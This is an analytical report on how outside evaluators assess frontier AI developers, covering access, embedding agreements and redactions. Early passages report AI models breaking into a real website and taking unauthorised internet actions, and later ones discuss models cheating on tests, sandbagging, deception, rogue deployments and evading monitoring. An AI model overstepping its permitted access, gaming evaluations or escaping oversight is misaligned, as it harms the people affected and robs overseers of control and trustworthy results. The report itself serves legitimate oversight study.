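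Anthropic calls this more an operational failure than a fault in its models, and it has an interest in doing so. But OpenAI (2026) independently reports the same kind of failure at Irregular, where one of OpenAI's models broke into a real website. It also describes a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately given models internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would, but hadn't told them which uses were allowed. Models from OpenAI and another developer then took unauthorised actions on the internet. The institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the test began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. Monitoring kept this incident much shorter than the one at Irregular.

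The incidents at Irregular also show that a model can mistake the real world for a test, the opposite problem to evaluation awareness. One of the three Claude models correctly suspected that it was on the real internet, then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. An older model recognised that it had reached a real system and carried on. The newest stopped once it had evidence that its target was real, but it had already broken in. Anthropic rightly warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

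Attackers also target evaluators. Earlier in 2026 someone stole a key METR used to access public models, and attackers later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but evaluators will hold more valuable information as developers share more with them.

After the incidents at Irregular, Anthropic said that test environments increasingly need the same security as any other system that runs its models, and promised to check its vendors more rigorously. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on the scope and safeguards of outside tests. Both responses are sensible, but they also give developers another reason to decide who may test their models and how.

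### Must a good assessor be an insider?

The shortage of skilled people supports the awkward argument that the only people competent to judge a developer may be its current and former employees and others who depend on its cooperation. Much of what an assessor needs to know about frontier models is secret, goes out of date within months, and is easiest to learn by building the models or working beside people who do.

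If that is right, evaluators gain competence by giving up some independence. Former employees may own shares in the company, have friends there or hope to go back. Brundage and colleagues point out that many experts on frontier AI hold shares in the companies that build it, and that excluding them all could leave too few qualified auditors. They would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company under audit, and make everyone else disclose theirs. They would let someone who had recently left a developer work on a narrow technical question as a subcontractor, but not lead the audit. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that even evaluators who have never worked for a developer can face doubts about their social ties.

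But the argument applies to only part of the work. An insider's knowledge helps most in getting a new model to perform at its best and in understanding how the company trained it. Assessing a whole company also requires people who can break into computer networks, judge a biology experiment, read board papers and notice when an interviewee is being evasive. Plenty of people outside AI companies can do these things. Conventional security testing is already a mature business, and some developers use it. Many academic researchers also have the technical skills, and Brundage and colleagues propose training them to work on audits part-time.

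They propose combining these skills through subcontracting or consortia, with a lead auditor who would coordinate the specialists and take responsibility for the scope, conclusions and report. For example, a large accounting firm could supply the audit procedures and bring in a specialist evaluator to test the models. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than a hundred signatories, proposes a looser arrangement in which each developer takes in several evaluation organisations with deep expertise in different risks and encourages them to say where they disagree.

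Brundage and colleagues warn that in larger teams responsibility can become blurred, quality can vary, and information can get lost between organisations. At Irregular, a misunderstanding between just two companies about whether a test was online lasted for months. A lead auditor who relies on five specialists has to watch for such misunderstandings with each of them, and needs to know enough about each subject to recognise poor work.

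Accreditation could help ensure that evaluators are competent. Brundage and colleagues propose a programme in which individuals would first show basic knowledge of AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could then earn endorsements in specialties such as biosecurity or information security. Organisations would qualify through their accredited staff and quality controls. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work, which would let newcomers learn on the job.

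An exam to certify auditors would be easy to get wrong. The people best able to write it belong to the same small group whose skills it would certify, and an exam written in 2025 would probably have missed the problems METR had with Sol. It would be better to check auditors' work. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and measuring how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. A body that supervised auditors could use the results to decide which of them keep their accreditation.

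### What written standards cover

Existing standards describe good evaluations more than they define competent evaluators. Brundage and colleagues call AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation. The requirements they cite from it mostly concern independence and disclosure. For example, fees must not depend on the result, and evaluators must be free to choose their methods.

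The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes and agencies whose members include Britain, the United States, Japan and the European Union, published technical guidance in July 2026. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* tells third-party evaluators to define exactly what they want to measure before they choose a test, and to check that the test measures it. They should also look for signs that the model has seen the questions before, and compare automatic marking with human judgments on a sample of answers. If they adjust their prompts to get better results from a model, they should record each change and its effect.

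This advice is sound but meant for beginners. The network expects automated tests to be among the first that new evaluators run. Its advice doesn't cover how to build a test or interpret the results. It also excludes tests of AI agents, attempts to break safeguards, and studies of whether a model helps people do harm, though the network says that many of the practices apply to agents too. An evaluator could follow all of the advice and still not know what to do with Sol's cheating runs.

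In guidance from May 2026, OpenAI asks evaluators to say whether they are estimating the most a model can do, comparing models, or testing safeguards, because each needs a different set-up. A comparison should give every model the same tasks and budget, while an estimate of a model's best performance should use the strongest tools a capable user would have. OpenAI also asks evaluators to report those choices, look for cheating, refusals, faulty tasks and sandbagging, and show how confirmed cases affected the score. METR did much of this a month later when it published Sol's results with cheating treated in three ways.

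OpenAI has a lot of relevant experience, and its advice would often make its own models look more dangerous, since better tools and larger budgets bring out more ability. But it is also being assessed, and it hopes its recommendations will influence national and international standards. Evaluators should have at least as much say in those standards as developers. They also still need guidance on testing whether a model is inclined to deceive or sabotage, which is Apollo's specialty. The government network leaves such tests out, and OpenAI says more work is needed on how to run them.

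## What developers let evaluators see

Evaluators can examine only what the developer makes available. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into how far evaluators can get into the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. Before 2026, evaluators of frontier models usually had little access in any of these respects.

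### The kinds of access

With black-box access, evaluators can send the model requests and read its answers, and sometimes its written reasoning, but they can't look inside it. They may get versions the public never sees, such as one that doesn't refuse harmful requests. Outsiders need at least black-box access to determine whether an unreleased model has a particular dangerous ability. Evaluators who have to wait for the release find out no sooner than everyone else, and filters on the public product may still hide the ability.

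Grey-box access gives evaluators partial access to the model's workings. They can retrain the model on their own examples to see whether an ability it has learned to withhold comes back. They can also see the probability the model gives to each possible next token, which lets them estimate the chance of a harmful answer too rare to turn up in a test. Suppose a model gives such an answer once in 10,000 requests. An evaluator who collects 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of never seeing it, yet a product that handles a million such requests would give it about 100 times. The evaluator can instead calculate the answer's chance directly by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens. The result covers only one wording, so it understates the danger if the model could say the same thing in many ways.

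White-box access is full access to a model, which lets evaluators read and change the numbers that pass through the network as it runs, and retrain it towards any goal they choose. They need this access to check whether a model would still behave well if it couldn't tell a test from real use. They would look for the internal pattern that goes with suspecting a test, suppress it and run the test again. The result would need careful interpretation, because suppressing one pattern may disturb others.

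Evaluators need a developer's documents and data to check whether its public account matches its own evidence, because even white-box access to a model doesn't show this. In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research by a factor of less than two. METR read the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was consistent with the private one, but only someone who had read both could see how close to two Anthropic thought the speed-up was. In its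 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought these models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Evaluators can also use documents to find plain errors. When METR reviewed the February report, it found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in an internal survey as a "no". The sample was small, so one answer mattered more than usual.

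Some of what a developer's employees know or worry about isn't written down, so evaluators need to talk to them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". But employees may be guarded with an outsider, especially if their employer knows who has talked to whom.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. Charnock and colleagues think black-box access with minimal information would meet the lowest of the code's three standards, "best practice". If they are right, a company could comply without letting evaluators see inside the model, and could give them only simple assertions about its own tests.

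### From short tests to whole companies

For years, outside testers mostly got brief, black-box access to models before release. In April 2025, METR said it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR thought more effort would have brought out better performance from the model. It also said that testing a model's abilities before release was not enough by itself to manage the risks. It had made a similar argument that January, in a post listed in METR's *Updates*, because models can be dangerous before they are released to the public. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

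Testing windows stayed short later in 2025, when Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. The EU code treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. With three weeks or less, evaluators can run the tests they already have and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually can't design new tests or repeat ones that failed. A longer window takes more of the developer's staff time and may delay the release. The model may also change so much in 20 days that the results apply to a version nobody will use.

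Evaluators also had to take a lot on trust. In one 2025 evaluation, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, but METR could not have checked this without seeing those results.

METR changed its approach for its first Frontier Risk Report. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, it assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI without tying the work to any model's release. It wanted to know whether AI agents used inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running by themselves without human knowledge or permission. Testing a finished model could not answer this question, because the answer depends on what a company lets its agents do and how closely it watches them.

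Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and non-public information about the model's abilities, how its staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company. After each company approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose, METR wrote a single public report. The companies had no right to approve that report, though they received a draft a week before publication and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them highly robust against attempts to stop them.

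This process let METR study conditions inside the companies that a release test would have missed. But METR still depended on the companies for much of the evidence, and it acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to hold them robustly to account. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could leave without giving a reason, and METR would not disclose that it had left. METR says its need for good working relationships with developers influenced this design. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on safety or capabilities. This made it easier for them to take part, but it made the pilot less useful to readers who wanted to know which company was taking the greatest risk.

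### Apollo's case for working inside the developer

In September 2026 Apollo Research argued that outside testing can be meaningful only if evaluators work inside the developer with the same access as employees. Its argument has three premises.

The first premise is that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. A model with aims of its own might start a rogue deployment or try to corrupt the training of its successor. Apollo's example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo says the incident arose much too early in development for a test of the final model to catch. METR's findings about small rogue deployments also support this premise, because they concerned agents that companies were already using internally.

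Apollo's second premise is that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures, controls and habits as on the model. If two companies ran identical models, one might respond quickly to worrying behaviour while the other ignored it. This premise is the hardest to dispute, because no test of the model could reveal that difference.

The third is evaluation awareness. A finished model may behave well because it suspects it is being tested, which makes a clean result hard to trust. Evaluators inside the company could study how the model behaved during training and in ordinary work, where it may have had less reason to suspect a test.

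These premises make a strong case for letting evaluators see more than the final model, and see it earlier, but they don't by themselves show that evaluators have to work in the developer's offices with an employee's access. METR addressed the first two in its Frontier Risk Report by having companies supply internal models and information. The argument for embedding is stronger when evaluators need to check whether a company has left something out, because if they can search its systems, they don't have to know in advance which document to request. Embedding helps less with the third premise, since a model can recognise a test just as easily when it runs on the developer's own computers. To address that problem, evaluators need access to the model's internal workings or to records of real use.

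Apollo had also been preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself, which is a reason to ask whether less access would be enough.

Developers object on grounds of security, confidentiality and staff time. Evaluators could learn things that would help an attacker, such as how to get round a safety filter. A dishonest evaluator could use a model that doesn't refuse harmful requests to plan a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues point out that even token probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design, and that white-box access might let someone reconstruct some of its weights. They also warn that an evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry one company's know-how to another. This worry is quite realistic now that METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

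Most of these risks have familiar remedies. Evaluators can study a model through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers, and use accounts that expire automatically. Developers can log what evaluators open. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share directly. These precautions take staff time at the developer, though appointing one person to coordinate the evaluation would help.

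Evaluators also take their own precautions. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, and they refer to it by a codename. This reduces the number of people who could leak a secret, but those researchers still know it if they later evaluate a rival developer's model. Keeping separate teams for rival developers would help, but evaluators are already short of staff.

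Embedding evaluators could be safer for the developer than sending a model or documents elsewhere, because the evaluators work on its equipment and under its controls. Security is therefore a better reason to supervise evaluators than to limit what they see. Confidentiality is a harder problem, because the information that would best support an evaluator's conclusion may also be what a competitor most wants to know.

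### The agreements of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, "ongoing, employee-like access". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the evaluators would check whether the company kept to its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. On 12 September, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to Mowshowitz.

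Evaluators and developers then began to say what embedding should involve. The AI Evaluator Forum asked developers to let evaluators examine incidents, training, deployment and oversight, and to disclose how much access they had given. OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to work on and seven principles for them to follow (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the pledges but warned that embedding might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the developer's decisions.

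Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October that METR's team had started work. Its six members use Anthropic's equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). "Employee-like" access means access to internal tools and information close to what the developer's own risk assessors have. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does.

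OpenAI's four agreements followed a month later. Each one covers a particular piece of work.

| Agreement | Evaluators' staff | Duration | Systems and evidence covered | Control over staff, access and disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Internal tools and systems, with access like an employee's | Anthropic can end the arrangement |
| OpenAI and METR | — | Two assessments intended | At first, OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run: versions of the model saved during training, records of its behaviour, and monitoring records | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run, access and resources |
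| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six | Four months | At first, selected released and unreleased models, training data, test results, records of changes to training, and behaviour that monitoring had flagged | Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with employees who are not on an approved list |
| OpenAI and Transluce | — | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one of them internal; selected alignment tests; many transcripts; documents arguing that the models are safe | OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides requests for more access; disputes can go up to a board committee |
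| OpenAI and Goodfire | — | — | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | — |

Apollo will use its access to test four claims:

- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developer's control.
- Demanding tests and simulated attacks do not bring such behaviour out.
- No model has attempted it during internal use.
- If a model did plan it, the reasoning would be detectable.

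Apollo would need nearly complete records of what the models had done to establish the third claim, though a single counterexample would disprove it. The behaviour that OpenAI's monitoring flagged is a good place to start, but it leaves out any attempts the monitoring missed.

The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* show how much control a developer can keep. Before the pilot starts, OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, and it can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce may ask for more access during the work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If the two disagree, Transluce goes first to its contact at the company. It can then appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that isn't enough, Transluce can take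 its concerns to the committee directly.

Screening for security makes sense when outsiders will handle unreleased models. But a developer could use the same power to exclude a critic, and the public would find it hard to tell the real reason. The committee gives Transluce someone to appeal to above the managers whose work it assesses, although the committee is still part of OpenAI's governance.

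Three days before OpenAI announced the agreements, Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. Von Arx agreed, telling NPR that the evaluators had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily invited credible evaluators, but thinks the company appears to be retreating from Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI did not mention the pledge when it announced the agreements, and hopes that the pilot will lead to fuller access.

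OpenAI attributes the difference to starting carefully. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models". A spokesperson told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. The company also said that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

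OpenAI is right that the practice is new and has no common standard, although the AI Evaluator Forum had published minimum conditions two months earlier. Novelty is a fair reason for a limited pilot, but it doesn't explain why Altman promised employee-like access before the company was ready to give it. Anthropic had already started to provide such access despite the same lack of standards. The critics have the stronger case about the pledge, but the pilot still has value because it lets evaluators see training records and unreleased models, which is much more than they could see in 2025.

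### Where the agreements fall on the assurance scale

Brundage and colleagues published their AI Assurance Levels before any of these agreements existed, so placing the agreements on the scale takes some judgment. None of them reaches AAL-3, the level at which auditors can examine any system or decision and would detect most concealment.

Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closest to AAL-2. METR's staff can use the company's own tools to look for evidence, and METR has already compared public and private versions of a risk report. But METR's first assessment with this level of access dealt mainly with how much AI was speeding up research. An AAL-2 audit would also sample evidence and interview people across the company's departments, which is a lot of work for six people. The agreement allows AAL-2 assurance on the questions METR has time to pursue, but less assurance about Anthropic as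 a whole.

Apollo's agreement also provides AAL-2 kinds of evidence, including training records and conversations with researchers, and it lasts for months. But it covers only one danger, and the interviews are weaker evidence because an employee with something awkward to report may not be on the approved list. METR's first assessment at OpenAI is narrower still, covering one training run. METR can study that run in considerable depth and choose what to look for, so it could reach AAL-2 confidence about it. Neither agreement would support more than an AAL-1 conclusion about OpenAI as a company.

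Transluce's pilot belongs at AAL-1, even though its access to the internal model and the transcripts goes somewhat beyond what that level usually involves. The pilot lasts only six weeks, and OpenAI selects which tests Transluce reviews. Transluce is judging how well OpenAI's tests capture deception and other bad behaviour, so if OpenAI left out its weakest tests, Transluce could assess the rest accurately and still give readers too favourable an impression of the full set.

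Goodfire doesn't really fit on the scale. It may see further into the models than any of the others, but its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve training. Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. Goodfire plans to publish some of what it learns, and its help may make the models safer, but people outside OpenAI can't treat that help as an independent assessment of the company.

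### What a developer can take back

Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it, as Gyges argues. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. Gyges concludes that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic, which goes too far. In May 2026 METR criticized the evidence in Anthropic's February report, and Anthropic still gave METR more access in October. In November, with that access, METR questioned how Anthropic had presented its August figures. But both times METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. Nobody yet knows what a developer would do if its evaluators found something that should stop a major release.

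A developer's power to leave also makes published assessments harder to interpret. If ten companies joined a process like METR's pilot and two left after reading unfavourable private reports, the public would see eight results and never learn about the other two. METR named four participants in its Frontier Risk Report, but because it had offered a silent exit, readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. Requiring evaluators to announce every engagement at the start, and to say when a developer ends one early, would solve this problem without revealing technical secrets.

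Narrowing access is harder to notice than ending it. Transluce will partly address this by publishing what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions, which gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse without good cause. But evaluators can only request records they know or suspect exist, and they are less likely to learn of others if they can't talk freely to staff or read internal messages.

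The developer also decides whether to give an evaluator access again. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but haven't settled the details. The pilot should end in mid-January, so Transluce may be writing up its findings on OpenAI while negotiating what OpenAI will let it see next.

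## What evaluators may publish

Evaluators who work inside a developer learn far more than their readers do. If they can publish only their conclusions and not their evidence, other experts can't check their reasoning and the public has to trust them. That may still be an improvement, because most details about the technology and its risks have come from AI companies themselves, as Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. How much of an improvement it is depends on how much control the developer has over a report before publication.

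### How a developer can control a report

The strongest power a developer can have over publication is a veto, which lets it stop a report altogether. METR says that some of its earlier arrangements required companies' approval for certain evaluation reports. Readers can't take into account a report they don't know exists, so a veto makes the published reports, as a group, look more favorable than the full set of evaluations. Vetoes now seem to be going out of use. The companies in METR's Frontier Risk Report had no veto over the public report, Anthropic has none over METR's risk assessments, and OpenAI says its four embedded assessors publish independently.

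Redaction is milder, but it can remove most of a report's evidence. A contract can limit redaction to a list of protected interests, so that the developer has to show that each passage it wants removed affects one of them. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter on embedding proposes limiting redaction to critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security and public safety. Other contracts let the developer ask for the removal of anything that isn't already public. This restricts redaction very little, since evaluators go inside a company to see what isn't public.

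Transluce accepted the broader kind. OpenAI will receive its report before release and can request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information". Transluce can object, but it has to take the dispute to OpenAI's managers and then to the board committee described earlier. Apollo Research got a useful limit on such requests. According to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI could still leave an awkward finding in place and ask Apollo to remove the confidential data that would persuade a sceptic.

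OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. A short delay is sensible when a report describes a weakness that an attacker could use before the company fixes it. But a delay can do a lot of damage even if the report's text stays the same. When METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November, the company was planning to sell shares to the public later that month. If METR had published a month later, investors might have had to decide whether to buy shares before they could read the assessment.

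Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will study at least one. This restriction is hard to reconcile with the main argument for embedding, which is that some of the worst risks arise before a model's release. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests missed deception in the internal model but worked well on released ones, it could publish only the favorable result.

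The most unusual term, in Apollo's agreement, bars Apollo from publishing information based on its conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was off for two weeks, for example, Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records and publish what it found. Without such records, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions, but not report what the engineer had said.

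There is a reasonable case for this rule, because employees misremember things and speculate about projects they only partly understand, and a fact the company has formally confirmed is better evidence than a casual remark. But the rule is most restrictive where interviews are most valuable, which is in learning what the company has not written down or would rather not confirm.

| Agreement | What the developer can have removed | Other limits on publication | What the evaluator can tell readers about the limits |
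|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR (November assessment) | Any non-public information | — | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether any finding depended significantly on it |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Information from staff needs OpenAI's attestation or independent proof | How redactions and refused attestations affect the conclusions, and how redactions affect readers' ability to assess them |
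| OpenAI and Transluce | Intellectual property and other non-public information | No results about internal-only models | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions |

Anthropic's terms are somewhat unclear. EconoTimes reports that under the arrangement Anthropic announced in October, the company can still require redactions of "certain sensitive findings". That sounds narrower than the right it had in METR's November assessment. METR began that assessment in August, so the two sets of terms may not be the same. Anthropic's other evaluators have more limited rights to publish than METR does.

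Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will therefore see the results on internal models that the public can't. This helps if managers have been too optimistic with the board, but it doesn't help anyone outside OpenAI judge whether the committee responded well.

### The right to say that something is missing

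In return, evaluators have asked for the right to tell readers how the redactions affected the report. Transluce can say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions "meaningfully impacted" its conclusions. Removing evidence from the published report limits what readers can check, but it may not meet that condition, because Transluce will have seen the evidence and can still reach the same conclusions.

Suppose an evaluator reports that a monitoring system caught 95% of simulated attacks, and the developer redacts the number of attacks. If there were 1,000, the true rate is probably between about 93% and 96%. If there were only 20, it could plausibly be as low as 75%. The evaluator can word its conclusion to reflect the sample size, but readers can't tell how precise the 95% figure is. Apollo's agreement addresses this by letting Apollo explain how redactions affect readers' ability to assess its conclusions.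 METR has a similar right to say whether a finding depended on redacted information.

Readers of such a warning still can't tell which way the missing evidence points, and describing that evidence too precisely could reveal what was withheld. METR ran into this problem in November, when it found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

The right does make heavy redaction embarrassing. Brinsa's article on the November assessment is titled *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, and the full headline of Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) also mentions the redactions. A developer that expects such coverage has some reason to redact less next time, though it might also decide to show the evaluator less.

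### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR investigated whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic let them use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

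Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This figure measures something different from the research speed-up in Anthropic's August report, because models can also improve faster for reasons other than AI, such as more computing power.

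The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny gives METR's figures:

- Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, one year brings nearly two years' worth of the earlier progress.
- Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.
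- Including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR thinks Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80% of it, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. It thought other causes had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

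METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching those conclusions. METR disclosed this at the top of the assessment and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It said the table and notes in the text covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

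Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is defensible on safety grounds. If faster AI research is dangerous, publishing an assessment that helped rivals speed up would add to the danger. But a company preparing to sell its shares also has commercial reasons to keep the same information secret. Since both motives would lead to much the same redactions, readers can't tell from the published text which one explains a borderline redaction.

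METR published its benchmark analysis and showed how sensitive it is to the choice of method, so Brinsa's complaint that the public got the verdict without the evidence is too strong. But on its own, that analysis fits anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. A reader who settles on "about twice" is relying partly on METR's judgment of material that only METR and Anthropic have seen. METR's openness about its doubts is a good reason to give that judgment some weight, but nobody outside the two organizations can check whether METR interpreted the material correctly.

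### Earlier reviews

OpenAI reviewed the text of METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 before METR published it. The published version left out further details of METR's "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report. The checklist was a set of assumptions that METR had asked OpenAI to confirm because METR's conclusions depended on them. In answer to a reader's question, Lucas Sato of METR said that the redactions had not affected METR's conclusions or tone. He thought a review by the company was reasonable for a public document that METR didn't intend as formal oversight.

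Anthropic had less power over the text of the second report than OpenAI had over the first, but it removed a larger amount of important evidence. METR's deeper access probably explains much of the increase. In 2025 METR had to rely on OpenAI's assurances on some matters, and these contained little confidential information. At Anthropic it saw data that would be valuable to a competitor. A company that shows its evaluators nothing will have nothing to redact, so the amount of redaction is a poor measure of a developer's openness.

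An evaluator can also use its access to check the redactions in a developer's own report. Anthropic asked for this in 2025, and METR published its findings in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR considered what kinds of information Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were good, whether the redactions balanced Anthropic's interests fairly against the public's, and whether any of them affected METR's disagreements with the report. It found the redactions fairly small and reasonable on balance, which gave readers outside assurance that they didn't hide something worse. METR also got Anthropic to publish a summary of two redacted points that mattered to METR's conclusions, including how the company had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between models.

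That review also shows how a report can change before publication. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published one listed 9 and 3. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems in the meantime, which is the purpose of a review. But people who read only the final documents would see a better report and a milder review, and might overestimate how well Anthropic had done without help.

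METR found a good solution in May 2026, when it published two versions of its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. One covered the report as METR had received it, and the other accounted for the changes Anthropic was expected to make. METR recommended that readers use the original.

In its original review, METR said that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied on the company's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion partly because of its own tests of the model and partly because there was no public report that the model had automated research in a key field. If METR had published only the updated review, readers might never have learned how weak the original argument was. Publishing both versions revealed no trade secrets, so other evaluators could easily do the same.

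Even so, the developer decides what goes into its report, and evidence it leaves out isn't marked for readers the way a redaction is. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the February section contained no specific redactions for METR to judge, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic had been right to leave out non-public evidence.

### What METR chose to leave out

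Evaluators also limit what gets published. METR said in its first Frontier Risk Report that, besides offering companies the silent exit described earlier, it had set what it called a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and had left out unflattering claims in some cases.

METR says it left out these claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Those are good reasons to cut a claim. But METR also says that its need for good relationships with companies affected some of its judgments, so it may have been stricter with unflattering claims than with flattering ones. Readers can't check this without seeing the claims, and METR may find it hard to be sure itself. METR stands by its conclusions, and it deserves credit for disclosing both the omissions and the influence of its company relationships.

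METR said in the report that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But it noted only redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it acknowledged was subjective. Companies also removed a number of interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not mention those individually. The statement could therefore be accurate even though readers had lost much of what would have made the claims convincing. METR wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public.

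### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, whose members include evaluators, has tried to supply common standards. Its AEF-1 sets out minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations, with a checklist that evaluators complete. METR used it for the Frontier Risk Report, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. The conditions serve different purposes:

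- The developer must not have "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". This prevents a company from setting up a subsidiary and presenting it as an outsider.
- The evaluator's fee must not depend on the result. This removes the crudest reason to be lenient, though an evaluator may still hope to be invited back.
- The evaluator must be free to choose its methods, so that the developer can't insist on a test it knows its model will pass. Freedom of method is worth less if the evaluator can't get the data a better method needs.
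- The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. The checklist asks, for instance, whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. Competitors' shareholdings in the evaluator also have to be disclosed.

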